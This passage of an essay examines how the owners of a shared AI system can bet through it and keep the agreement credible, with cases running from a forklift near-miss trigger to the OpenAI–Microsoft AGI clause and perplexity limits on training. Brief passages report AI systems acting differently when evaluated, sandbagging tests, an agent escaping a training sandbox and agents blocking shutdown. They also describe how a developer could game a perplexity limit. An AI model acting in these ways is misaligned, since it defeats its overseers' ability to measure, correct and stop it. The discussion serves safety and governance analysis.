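Any limit on how far the weights can move has to apply to the total shift over a week or a month, because a limit on each reading is not enough. If each of Alice's ten results counted as a separate reading and could multiply the ratio by at most 1.5, she would still reach about 58 to 1. The principals can also use a measure averaged over several months, such as the research groups' replication rates. One arranged success then matters less, but a better forecaster also takes longer to gain weight.

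The system itself can influence the bet, because its actions affect what it observes. Suppose the robot in the cake example can either halve the cake without looking at it, which gives each owner a utility of 20, or look at the color first, which lowers each owner's utility by 2. If the robot looks and then gives the whole cake to whoever bet on that color, each owner expects 27 − 2 = 25. A Pareto-optimal policy can therefore make the robot look at the color even though neither owner cares about it. The owners' actual utilities then add up to 26, instead of the 40 they would get from halving the cake.

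The system's choices can also stop evidence from arriving. Suppose one research group says that its method works in 60% of experiments, a second group says 50%, and the first group is right. The method's first three experiments will all fail with probability 6.4%, and if they do, the first group's weight falls from 50% to about 34%. If the scheduling system then gives all the instrument time to the second group's method, no further result can correct the mistake. The groups can prevent this by reserving some hours for each method regardless of the weights, though this means sometimes running experiments that look unpromising.

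## Keeping the agreement after one side has lost

Critch and Russell suggest that open bets could make contracts easier to negotiate, but only if the parties stay "willing to uphold the contract after its implicit bets have been settled". Their theorem does not address this problem, because its principals have no control over the system once it starts. In practice, an owner who is losing can often switch the system off, withhold its data or take back its equipment.

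### What makes a loser pay

A homeowner who owes her builder a bonus may pay because he could sue her, or because she wants him to come back next year and fix the roof. If the money is already in escrow, her willingness to pay hardly matters. States and the owners of an AI system can't always rely on lawsuits, future business or escrow.

| | Between states | Between owners of one AI system |
|---|---|---|
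| Courts | They usually need both states' consent to hear a case, and can rarely force a state to obey | They work for companies under one legal system, but slowly |
| Escrow and collateral | Possible if both states trust whoever holds the assets | Possible if the owners hand money or equipment to a joint company |
| Reputation | Strong if other states can see the breach | Strong if the owners need other partners |
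| Future dealings | Strong between states that trade a lot | Strong while each owner still gains from the system, so weakest for the loser |

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article on international agreements about advanced AI, lists the difficulty of enforcing early promises to share AI's benefits as one obstacle to such agreements. A state that promises to share its gains if its AI projects succeed has to share them just when success has made it less dependent on the other states. Concern for its reputation and future dealings may then be too weak to make it keep its promise.

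States can also agree to penalties for leaving. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes an agreement to prevent the unsupervised development of superintelligence. Only parties could own or operate the AI chips that might lead to superintelligence, so a state that left would lose access to them.

Even when an AI system settles the bet by itself, the losing side can withdraw whatever it contributes, so the agreement has to remain worth keeping for that side.

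### Agreements that either side can leave

*Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (Thomas and Worrall, 1988) studies a firm and a worker who can each leave without penalty and use the open labor market. The worker dislikes risk and the firm doesn't mind it, so ideally the firm would pay her a steady wage. But if the market wage rises far enough, she will leave. The best contract that neither side ever wants to break then raises her wage just enough to keep her.

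Suppose she earns $20 an hour and the market wage jumps to $26. The firm may not have to match it, because she also values the protection she will get when the market falls. If $23 is enough to keep her, the firm pays $23. When the market drops back to $20, her wage stays at $23 unless the firm would rather replace her.

Thomas and Worrall (2007), in *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market*, explain why, under the best contract, a worker's wage falls only when the firm would otherwise leave and rises only when she would. If her wage fell when the firm had no wish to leave, the firm could instead pay her a little less before the fall and a little more after it. She would accept a slightly lower total for steadier pay, so the firm would gain.

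Whether people can share risk fully without a court depends on how much they value the future. *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota 1993) gives an example in which two people toss a coin each period. The winner gets one unit of food and the loser gets nothing. Their utility is the square root of what they eat, and they value each period half as much as the one before. Always splitting the food equally gives the person who has just won a total utility of 1.41, counting future periods. Keeping it all and never sharing again gives 1.5, so the winner stops sharing. If they valued each period 60% as much as the one before, splitting would give 1.77 and keeping it all 1.75, so the winner would share. People too impatient to split the food equally can still share some of it.

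*Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) provides evidence that people behave roughly this way. It tested the theory on households in three Indian villages, where neighbors help one another through bad harvests without written contracts. Its model, which allowed for social penalties and the loss of future help, predicted households' consumption better than a model of full sharing did, and could explain how consumption responded to income. It was less successful at explaining differences in average consumption, because richer households consumed less than it predicted.

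The same rule applies to a party's weight in joint decisions. *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply* (2026) states that if one spouse would be better off outside the household, that spouse's bargaining power must rise just enough to make staying as good as leaving.

### Adding a guarantee to the bet

These models assume that the parties have the same beliefs. *Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns* (Beker and Espino, 2015), a study of stock prices, lets the beliefs differ. In its two-party version, each party's weight follows the bet, as in Critch and Russell's theorem, unless the weight would fall below the minimum that keeps the party in the agreement, in which case it is set to that minimum.

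Suppose the two principals who gave a daily event chances of 60% and 50% are research groups that share a laboratory. On day 100, their AI system will divide the next year's instrument hours between them. Both groups have logarithmic utility, so without a guarantee, the best division is proportional to their weights. As before, the event happens on 60 of the 100 days, which leaves the group that said 50% with 12% of the weight.

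The 50% group could leave and rent instruments elsewhere, which would be as good to it as 20% of the shared hours. The 60% group has an equally good fallback. If the policy keeps giving 88% of the hours to the 60% group and 12% to the 50% group, the 50% group leaves, and each group ends up with the equivalent of 20%. The adjusted policy gives the 50% group 20% and the 60% group 80%. The 60% group loses 8 points of what it won, but keeps far more than the 20% it would have after a break-up.

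The table shows what each arrangement is worth at the start, when neither group knows who will win. Each figure is the guaranteed share of the hours that a group would accept in place of the arrangement. The rounded figures are the same for both groups.

| Arrangement | Worth a certain |
|---|---|
| The weights follow the bet, and nobody can leave | 70% |
| Either group can leave, and the policy raises a weight to 20% when necessary | 66% |
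| Even split, with no bet | 50% |
| Either group can leave, and the policy never adjusts | 28% |

The guarantee lowers the agreement's value to both groups by 4 points at the start, because each expects to be the one that gives up some of its share. The 60% group thinks there is a 62% chance that the guarantee will raise the other group's share and only a 4% chance that it will raise its own. The 50% group expects almost exactly the reverse. Beker and Espino show that the guarantee can never raise the value of the best agreement above what it would be if nobody could leave. Here, though, the groups can leave, and that makes an unadjusted bet much worse than no bet.

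If the system keeps settling bets after day 100, it starts from the new weights. If the event doesn't happen on day 101, the 50% group's weight rises from 20% to 24%. Without the adjustment, it would have risen from 12% to 14%. The adjustment permanently cancels the part of the group's loss that went below the minimum. As a result, a party with wrong beliefs never loses everything in Beker and Espino's model, unlike a bad forecaster in the markets that Sandroni studied.

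Unlike a minimum weight that principals adopt because it is fair, this guarantee depends only on how good the party's fallback is, so a party with no good alternative gets almost nothing from it. It also rewards principals for improving their fallbacks. A state that shares an AI system with a rival might keep its own project running only to raise its minimum weight, which would waste the money spent on that project.

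A deposit has the opposite effect. In Thomas and Worrall's 2007 model, any cost of quitting reduces what a party can gain by leaving. If the 50% group had to forfeit a deposit that brought its fallback down to 12%, it would accept the original division. Deposits therefore allow larger bets, but they also keep a loser in an agreement it regrets. Ligon and colleagues point out that being able to store wealth makes it easier for a household to manage alone, but also lets it post a bond.

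### Changing the terms later

The groups could leave out the guarantee and renegotiate if one of them threatens to leave. When the 50% group is about to leave, any division that gives each group more than 20% is better for both than a break-up, so refusing to talk would be foolish. But the original bet no longer determines the division, and if the groups bargain as equals, they may well settle on an even split.

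Suppose both groups expect from the beginning to go back to half each whenever the bet would leave either with less than 20%. The bet is then worth as much to each of them as a guaranteed 51%, barely more than having no bet. Each group knows it can't keep a large win, so it has little reason to join the bet.

Writing the minimum into the policy in advance prevents this if the groups stick to the policy. The loser gets the equivalent of its fallback, and the winner gets the rest. Ligon and colleagues describe a similar response to a party that breaks the agreement. The parties move to the efficient arrangement that gives the offender its minimum, rather than ending all cooperation, which would hurt both sides. The other party has no reason to renegotiate, because it is already getting the most it can.

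Some later changes help both sides. Under Critch and Russell's theorem, after any history the principals thought possible, the rest of a Pareto-optimal policy is still Pareto-optimal by their updated beliefs. So if nobody can leave, both sides can prefer a change only if something happens that the policy didn't allow for. For instance, the 50% group might reconsider and decide that 60% was right all along. Further bets would then only add risk, and both groups would prefer to fix their weights at a level slightly more favorable to the 60% group than the current one, so that group would keep what it had won. Parties might also need to replace a test that no longer exists, as J&J and Auris could have done when the 510(k) route closed.

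When one side proposes a change, the parties can ask whether they would have agreed to it at the start, before they knew who would win. They would have agreed to replace a discontinued test, but not to restore equal weights whenever one side lost.

### A policy that nobody can rewrite

The simplest way to make a bet inside an AI system credible is to build the system so that no principal can change its policy alone. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes something similar for states. Their AI agents would follow all instructions except those that would breach a chosen treaty, so each state could trust the others' agents to comply. If a government came to regret the treaty, its agents would still refuse orders to breach it.

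This conflicts with *corrigibility*, a standard aim of AI safety. A system is corrigible if it accepts correction, modification or shutdown by the people responsible for it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives three reasons why people may need to change a system's goal: they specified it badly, the system learned it wrongly, or they now want something else. The third reason is a problem for bets, because the loser nearly always wants something else. But the first two apply to systems that settle bets as much as to any others. The designers may have entered a principal's beliefs incorrectly, or the system may have learned to favor whoever sends it the most messages.

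Hudson also proposes a way to build a corrigible agent. The designers first let the agent refuse updates without penalty, so that it has no reason to take more drastic steps to prevent them. They then reward each action as though the agent had refused, and add a small bonus for accepting. In a simple grid world, such an agent heads straight for its target instead of first pressing a button that blocks shutdown requests, and it still accepts a request to shut down. Hudson's model has only one principal, the developer, who sends updates through designated channels. With two principals, the main question is who controls those channels.

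The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which obeys anyone. Both research groups are legitimate principals of their scheduling system, but the 50% group's request to restore equal weights would break the agreement. The designers therefore have to define legitimacy for each kind of request as well as for each person.

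One partial answer is to require joint consent for any change to the weights or to the rules that update them. This stops the loser from undoing its loss and the winner from taking more than it won. But a principal can also veto the repair of a fault that favors it. An arbiter who could correct only factual errors would remove most of that problem.

Another option is a safety stop that any principal can use alone and that leaves the weights unchanged. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) focuses on getting a system to shut down on request in specified circumstances, which is narrower than getting it to accept every alteration. Hudson instead treats shutdown as one kind of goal update. The difference matters when there are two principals, because both lose something when the system stops, while rewriting the weights benefits one and harms the other.

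Stopping the system can help the loser even if the weights don't change. If the groups went back to sharing the instruments equally whenever the system was off, the 50% group would stop it every day. They should instead divide the hours by the last recorded weights until it restarts. If nobody can use the instruments while the system is off, then of every 100 hours lost, the 60% group loses 88 and the 50% group loses 12. The 50% group can therefore threaten to stop the system while risking few of its own hours. Raising its weight to 20% would give it more to lose, but the 60% group would still lose four times as many hours.

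The principals could also let an independent inspector restart the system without the consent of whoever stopped it. That works for a system that schedules instruments. But a system that might do serious harm should be hard to restart, which makes a threat to stop it more powerful.

The principals also can't rely on the system to judge which stops are sincere. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that a stop cannot be assured from inside an AI agent, and that regulators should use permissions and outside controls that don't depend on the agent's cooperation. If each principal can use those controls alone, either can leave the agreement, but if both must act together, one can block a stop that the other thinks is urgent.

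The choice should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. In the laboratory, a loser who misuses the stop might deprive the groups of some or all of what they hoped to gain from betting. If a shared system could cause a catastrophe, its principals should keep the stop easy to use, even though a loser will sometimes use it to bargain. They should then make only small bets, so that the loser has little reason to do so.

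## Deals and rules about AI that depend on how AI turns out

The two research groups were betting only instrument time. When an AI system could hurt people, its stakeholders may disagree about whether it should run at all. A *trigger rule* can let them start running it despite the disagreement, because the rule changes what is allowed or required once a stated measurement crosses a threshold.

### A limit on near-misses

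Suppose a company wants an AI system to drive the forklifts in a warehouse. The workers expect 5 near-misses a month, and the company expects 1. Both define a near-miss as a forklift braking within a meter of a person. They agree that the system will run normally unless it records 4 or more near-misses in the first month. If it does, the forklifts will then enter only aisles that are closed to people.

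If near-misses happen independently and at a steady average rate of λ a month, the chance of exactly k in a month is e^(−λ) · λᵏ / k! (the Poisson distribution). At the workers' estimate of λ = 5, the chances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 near-misses are 0.7%, 3.4%, 8.4% and 14.0%. These add up to 26.5%, so the workers see a 73.5% chance of four or more near-misses, which would trigger the restriction. At the company's estimate of λ = 1, the same four chances add up to 98.1%, so the company sees a 1.9% chance of the restriction.

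Whether both sides accept also depends on what each would get without a deal. Suppose a month of normal running is worth 3 to each side, minus 1 for every near-miss, and a month in restricted mode is worth 1.5. Without a deal, the workers would keep things as they are, which is worth 0 to them, and the company would install conveyor belts, which would be worth 20 to it over the year.

| Arrangement for the year | Workers expect | Company expects |
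|---|---|---|
| Normal running throughout | −24 | 24 |
| Restricted mode throughout | 18 | 18 |
| Restricted after the first month if it has 4 or more near-misses | 4.3 | 23.9 |
| No agreement | 0 | 20 |

The workers reject normal running and the company rejects permanent restriction, but both prefer the trigger rule to what they would get without a deal. They could also have chosen a different threshold.

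| Near-misses that trigger the restriction | Chance of restriction, by the workers' forecast | Chance by the company's | Workers expect | Company expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0% | 26.4% | 12.9 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 8.0% | 9.7 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 73.5% | 1.9% | 4.3 | 23.9 |
| 5 | 56.0% | 0.4% | −2.5 | 24.0 |

The workers would agree to a threshold of 4 but not 5. They should ask for 3, though, which is worth 5.4 more to them than a threshold of 4 and only 0.3 less to the company.

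Unlike the bet on the color of the cake, this rule would make sense even if the parties had the same beliefs. A safety inspector who shared their values and was 80% sure that the company's forecast was right would also choose a trigger of 3. She would value that rule at 20.8, compared with 18 for permanent restriction and 14.4 for normal running. The rule does better because the first month gives evidence about whose forecast is right. Three near-misses are 2.3 times as likely at the workers' rate as at the company's.

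### Writing the rule into a specification

A formal safety specification states what a system must do precisely enough for a computer to check. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose combining such a specification with a mathematical model of the world and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the model is right. The workers and the company disagree about the model of the world, so a proof that near-misses will stay below 4 a month would rest on one side's forecast, and the other side would have no reason to trust it.

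The trigger can be proved without choosing between the forecasts. Let n(d) be the number of near-misses logged by the end of day d, and let mode(t) be the system's mode on day t. The core of the specification is then

for every day t: if n(t − 1) ≥ 4 or n(30) ≥ 4, then mode(t) = restricted

with the first condition applying only up to day 31 and the second only after it. The restriction therefore starts the day after the fourth near-miss instead of waiting for the month to end. The workers gain from that, and by the company's forecast it almost never matters.

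The parties would also need to agree that if the log has a gap, the system stays in restricted mode until someone repairs the sensor, and that it returns to normal running only with both sides' consent. Some protections, such as a walking-pace speed limit near people, should apply in both modes so that they don't depend on anyone's forecast.

A verifier can check that the software obeys these clauses for every possible log, but not that the log is accurate or that the restricted mode is as safe as the workers think. The specification doesn't include the forecasts of 5 and 1, so an engineer who reads it later won't see that it contains a bet. The parties should record their forecasts next to the rule to explain why the threshold is 4.

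### Where the rule could fail

The settlement clause has to define a near-miss precisely enough that people seldom argue about whether an incident counts. By the workers' forecast, there is a 32% chance that the count will be exactly 3 or 4, where reclassifying one incident can change the result. Unrecorded incidents matter even more. If the sensors fail to record one near-miss in five, the workers' chance of a restriction falls from 73.5% to 57%. The rule is then worth −2.2 to them and they should refuse it, so they should ask for a test of the sensors before signing.

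Both sides can also influence the count of near-misses. By each side's own forecast, the restriction over the remaining eleven months is worth 38.5 to the workers and costs the company 5.5. A worker could add a near-miss by stepping in front of a forklift, at some risk to himself. The company has less at stake but can change the count more easily. If it runs half as many forklifts in the first month, the expected number of near-misses at the workers' forecast rate falls to 2.5, and the chance of a restriction falls to 24%. Counting near-misses per thousand hours of driving would prevent this.

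The AI system may also behave differently while it is being measured. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more capable models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated. A system that recognized a 30-day driving test and drove carefully because of it would pass.

Repeating the count every month makes that harder to sustain. By the workers' forecast, the restriction would then have a 98% chance of starting within three months. But the company's chance of an undeserved restriction during the year would rise from 1.9% to about 21%. Almost no near-misses happen in restricted mode, so the parties also couldn't tell from the log that a restriction was a mistake. They could schedule a week of normal running each quarter to test again.

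### The AGI clause

The best-known contingent agreement about AI was between OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs.

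Different forecasts could have made the clause on rights after AGI attractive to both OpenAI and Microsoft. Suppose those rights were worth $20 billion to whoever held them, and that OpenAI gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving in time to matter, while Microsoft gave it 5%. Giving up the rights would cost Microsoft $1 billion by its own forecast, while gaining them would be worth $10 billion to OpenAI by its forecast. But OpenAI described its mission as making AGI benefit all of humanity, so it may have wanted to control AGI more than Microsoft did. That difference in values could have made the clause attractive to both companies even if their forecasts were the same.

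The clause had an obvious defect. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified*, OpenAI alone could declare AGI, although it would gain from the declaration. The charter's definition gave Microsoft little help in contesting a declaration, since people could argue for years about which work counts as economically valuable.

In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had added a financial test for AGI. According to Willison, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This protected Microsoft well, because it would lose its rights only when OpenAI could pay it in full. But the test no longer measured what the charter describes. A system that outperforms most workers might fail if competition kept its profits low, and a less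 capable product with a billion subscribers might pass. The test also depended on a forecast of the profits OpenAI's systems could generate, which the two companies could dispute.

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced, as part of its restructuring into a public benefit corporation, that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. The new terms also made less depend on the panel's finding.

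| Term | What happened to it on verified AGI, under the October 2025 agreement |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights, and Azure's exclusive right to sell access through OpenAI's programming interface | Ended |
| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft | Ended, though OpenAI would pay over a longer period |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Ended, or ended in 2030 if that came first |
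| Microsoft's rights to use models and products | Continued through 2032, including for models built after AGI |

Microsoft could also pursue AGI alone or with others. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, limits on computing power would apply to its models.

The panel guarded against the main danger, that OpenAI would make the declaration too early. A late declaration was less of a worry because OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft until it made one. It's sensible for the party that gains from an event to announce it and for a neutral party to check it. Under this arrangement, OpenAI gave up both sole control of the declaration and the prospect of withholding its most advanced models from Microsoft.

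TechRadar pointed out that nobody had said who would sit on the panel, who would choose them, or how they would decide. It also described AGI as now a formal, technical milestone, but the announcement did not define it. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition was unchanged, but they did not publish it.

OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the contingency on April 27, 2026. Under the amended terms, OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its license to models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft no longer pays a revenue share to OpenAI. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect.

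Nobody had declared AGI when the companies amended their agreement, so the bet was still unsettled, but their alternatives had changed. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, notes that OpenAI already had cloud deals with Google and Amazon, and that Microsoft had complained about the Amazon deal without going to court. One analyst she quotes thinks Microsoft was reducing its dependence on OpenAI and working more with Anthropic. Another thinks the change may ease regulators' concerns about customers being locked in to Microsoft.

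Fixed dates spare the companies a dispute over what AGI means, but they also remove a bet that both might have liked. Suppose that in April 2026 OpenAI expected the panel to verify AGI in two years, and Microsoft expected it in nine. Under the old terms, OpenAI would expect to pay Microsoft for two more years, and Microsoft would expect to be paid for nine. Payments through 2030 last under five years, so each company does worse by its own forecast. They might still prefer the fixed date if the other new terms compensate them, if their real forecasts were closer than this, or if a lawsuit over AGI could cost more than the bet was worth.

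The clause might also have taken effect in a world where neither the lost rights nor the money mattered much. Willison quotes a 2023 column in which the finance writer Matt Levine imagined OpenAI paying off its investors and then building a superintelligence so beneficial that nobody needed Microsoft's products. Caplan and Yudkowsky avoided this problem by having the doubter pay first.

### If-then commitments

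Most promises about future AI systems concern safety rather than revenue. Holden Karnofsky argued for one kind in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer commits in advance to having certain protections in place if a model reaches a certain capability, and to delaying the model if they are not. In his main example, the capability is walking a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the protection is that ordinary users can't easily get the model to do so.

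Karnofsky argued that people with very different forecasts can accept such a commitment. Someone who doubts that models will reach the threshold soon expects the commitment to impose almost no burden, while someone who expects them to reach it next year expects protection by then. They would disagree much more about a rule that required the same protections for every model today. As in the forklift example, the event is also evidence about what to do, so the commitment is not purely a bet.

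The worried party gives up the pause it wanted and accepts continued development until the threshold is reached. In return it is promised protection, which it gets only if the developer's tests detect the capability before anyone can use it to cause a catastrophe.

Companies began writing such commitments before Karnofsky's paper. Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, OpenAI its *Preparedness Framework* that December, and Google DeepMind its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds.

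Anthropic's commitments led it to strengthen protections against misuse and theft when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Acting without proof is sensible when a false alarm does much less harm than a missed danger. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own commitments.

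Other revisions loosened the companies' commitments. Days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic specified that its stronger security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first check that the adjustment would not add meaningfully to the overall risk, and would publicly disclose that it had made it. In February 2026 the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the commitment to stop on its own whenever its safeguards fell short. Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, arguing that if careful developers paused while others did not, the least careful would set the pace.

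This argument is strong, but it applies to a different agreement. The original promise depended only on a model's capability. The newer versions also depend on what competitors do, so a developer that believes its rivals won't stop can expect never to stop either. People who accepted the original promise because they expected capabilities to grow quickly would also need to forecast what rivals will do before accepting a newer version.

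Siméon Campos, who founded the nonprofit SaferAI, published an early critique, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). He compared the policies with established practice in risk management and objected that they did not say how likely a given harm could be before it became unacceptable. Without such a number, an outsider can't tell whether a threshold is strict or lax. Critics also object that the developer writes the threshold, runs the tests, interprets the results and can amend the policy. This is like letting the buyer in the company sale define approval, announce it and edit the contract afterwards.

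An if-then commitment also usually lacks a counterparty. When J&J neglected its milestones, Auris's former shareholders could sue because they had signed the contract. The people a safety framework is meant to protect have signed nothing and given nothing in return, so they have little to withhold when a company changes the terms. Defenders can answer that employees, journalists and regulators can still notice a change to a published promise and ask for reasons. A law or a contract with a customer could give someone the right to object, but would make a badly chosen threshold harder to correct.

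Developers have also paused when no threshold required it. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from other systems. In late November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks. Such pauses can respond to dangers that nobody listed in advance, but critics can't rely on developers to pause again.

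### A shared limit measured by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies adopt limits together. The idea began with *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Pachocki (2026) wanted a measure of progress that companies could compare. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one-half has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives it a quarter has a perplexity of 4. Researchers usually report the logarithm, called the loss.

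In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting new "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, and expecting current methods of checking models to get worse. Pachocki proposed limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

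This trigger rule depends on two uncertain events, a model reaching the limit and researchers reaching the milestone. A company that expects monitoring to improve quickly could sign because it thinks the limit will hardly delay it, while one that expects monitoring to fail could sign because it thinks the limit will stop everyone at a dangerous point.

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and that a developer should have to show it has enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies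 from falling behind, but they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

In Anthropic's December 4 reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed shared measures, published Anthropic's own loss figures, and said that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit.

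One drawback is that perplexity covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison, based on OpenAI's figures. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability.

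| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees the same pattern over a longer period. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came almost three years apart but differ little in perplexity, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them must have come from training after pretraining. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would be more restrictive now than it would have been then.

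The measure is also easy to game. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Kaplan argued that a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme case. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing it, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

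A developer could do the same thing less visibly by training its model to put 10% of its probability on a symbol that never appears in real text. Every correct guess then gets nine-tenths of the probability it would otherwise have had. If the loss uses natural logarithms, it rises by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105 per token, so a loss of 0.80 becomes about 0.91. When people use the model, the developer's software ignores the symbol, and the model performs as well as before. The right to continue training may be worth billions of dollars and the trick costs almost nothing, so the developer gains by interfering unless someone is likely to catch it.

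Larsen and colleagues think auditors could often catch it by reading the training code and data, and by giving a model a little extra training to bring out hidden abilities. They admit that some cases would be unclear, because a company might have ordinary technical reasons to change what its model learns to predict, or how it divides text into pieces, even if the change also raises the model's perplexity.

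Even honest companies would find it hard to compare their models' losses, because models divide text differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split each word into many more pieces, called tokens, than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 90, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. Their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, so a rule that stops models with a loss below 0.70 would stop only the second. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, and OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment was not hard. The companies would also have to test their models on the same text, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare.

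Kaplan's remaining objection is that if a limit kept companies from improving pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

The limit would still slow progress, by an uncertain amount. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among models that anyone can download and run, capability at a given perplexity has grown 52% as fast as frontier capability, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It might not hold, because companies forbidden to improve pretraining would work harder on everything else.

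Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect that people would notice blatant gaming and that the companies could then improve the standard. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better methods they weren't allowed to use. A company that left the agreement could apply them all at once, so leaving would become more attractive every month the limit lasted. For this reason they would also restrict research into better pretraining methods, although inspectors would have more trouble detecting this research than a large training run.

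Kaplan would replace the single limit with several measures: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check these measures. They are closer to what people fear, but a model that recognizes a test might score low on purpose, and the companies would have to agree on how to measure the acceleration of research. The choice of measure also affects which company would have to stop first. A perplexity limit is harder on a company whose strength is pretraining, and a capability limit is harder on one that gains most from reinforcement learning, so each company has a commercial reason to prefer a particular measure.

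The milestone that would lift the limit is the least settled part of Pachocki's rule. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, even if it is. If he is right, companies that sign because they expect a short delay are agreeing to an indefinite one. They could reduce that risk by naming, before anyone reaches the limit, the tests a new monitor must pass and the people who will run them. For example, auditors could hide a hundred deliberate acts of sabotage in a model's work and require the monitor to find at least 99. The companies would still disagree about when a monitor will pass, which is what lets them sign, but they would agree on whether one has passed.
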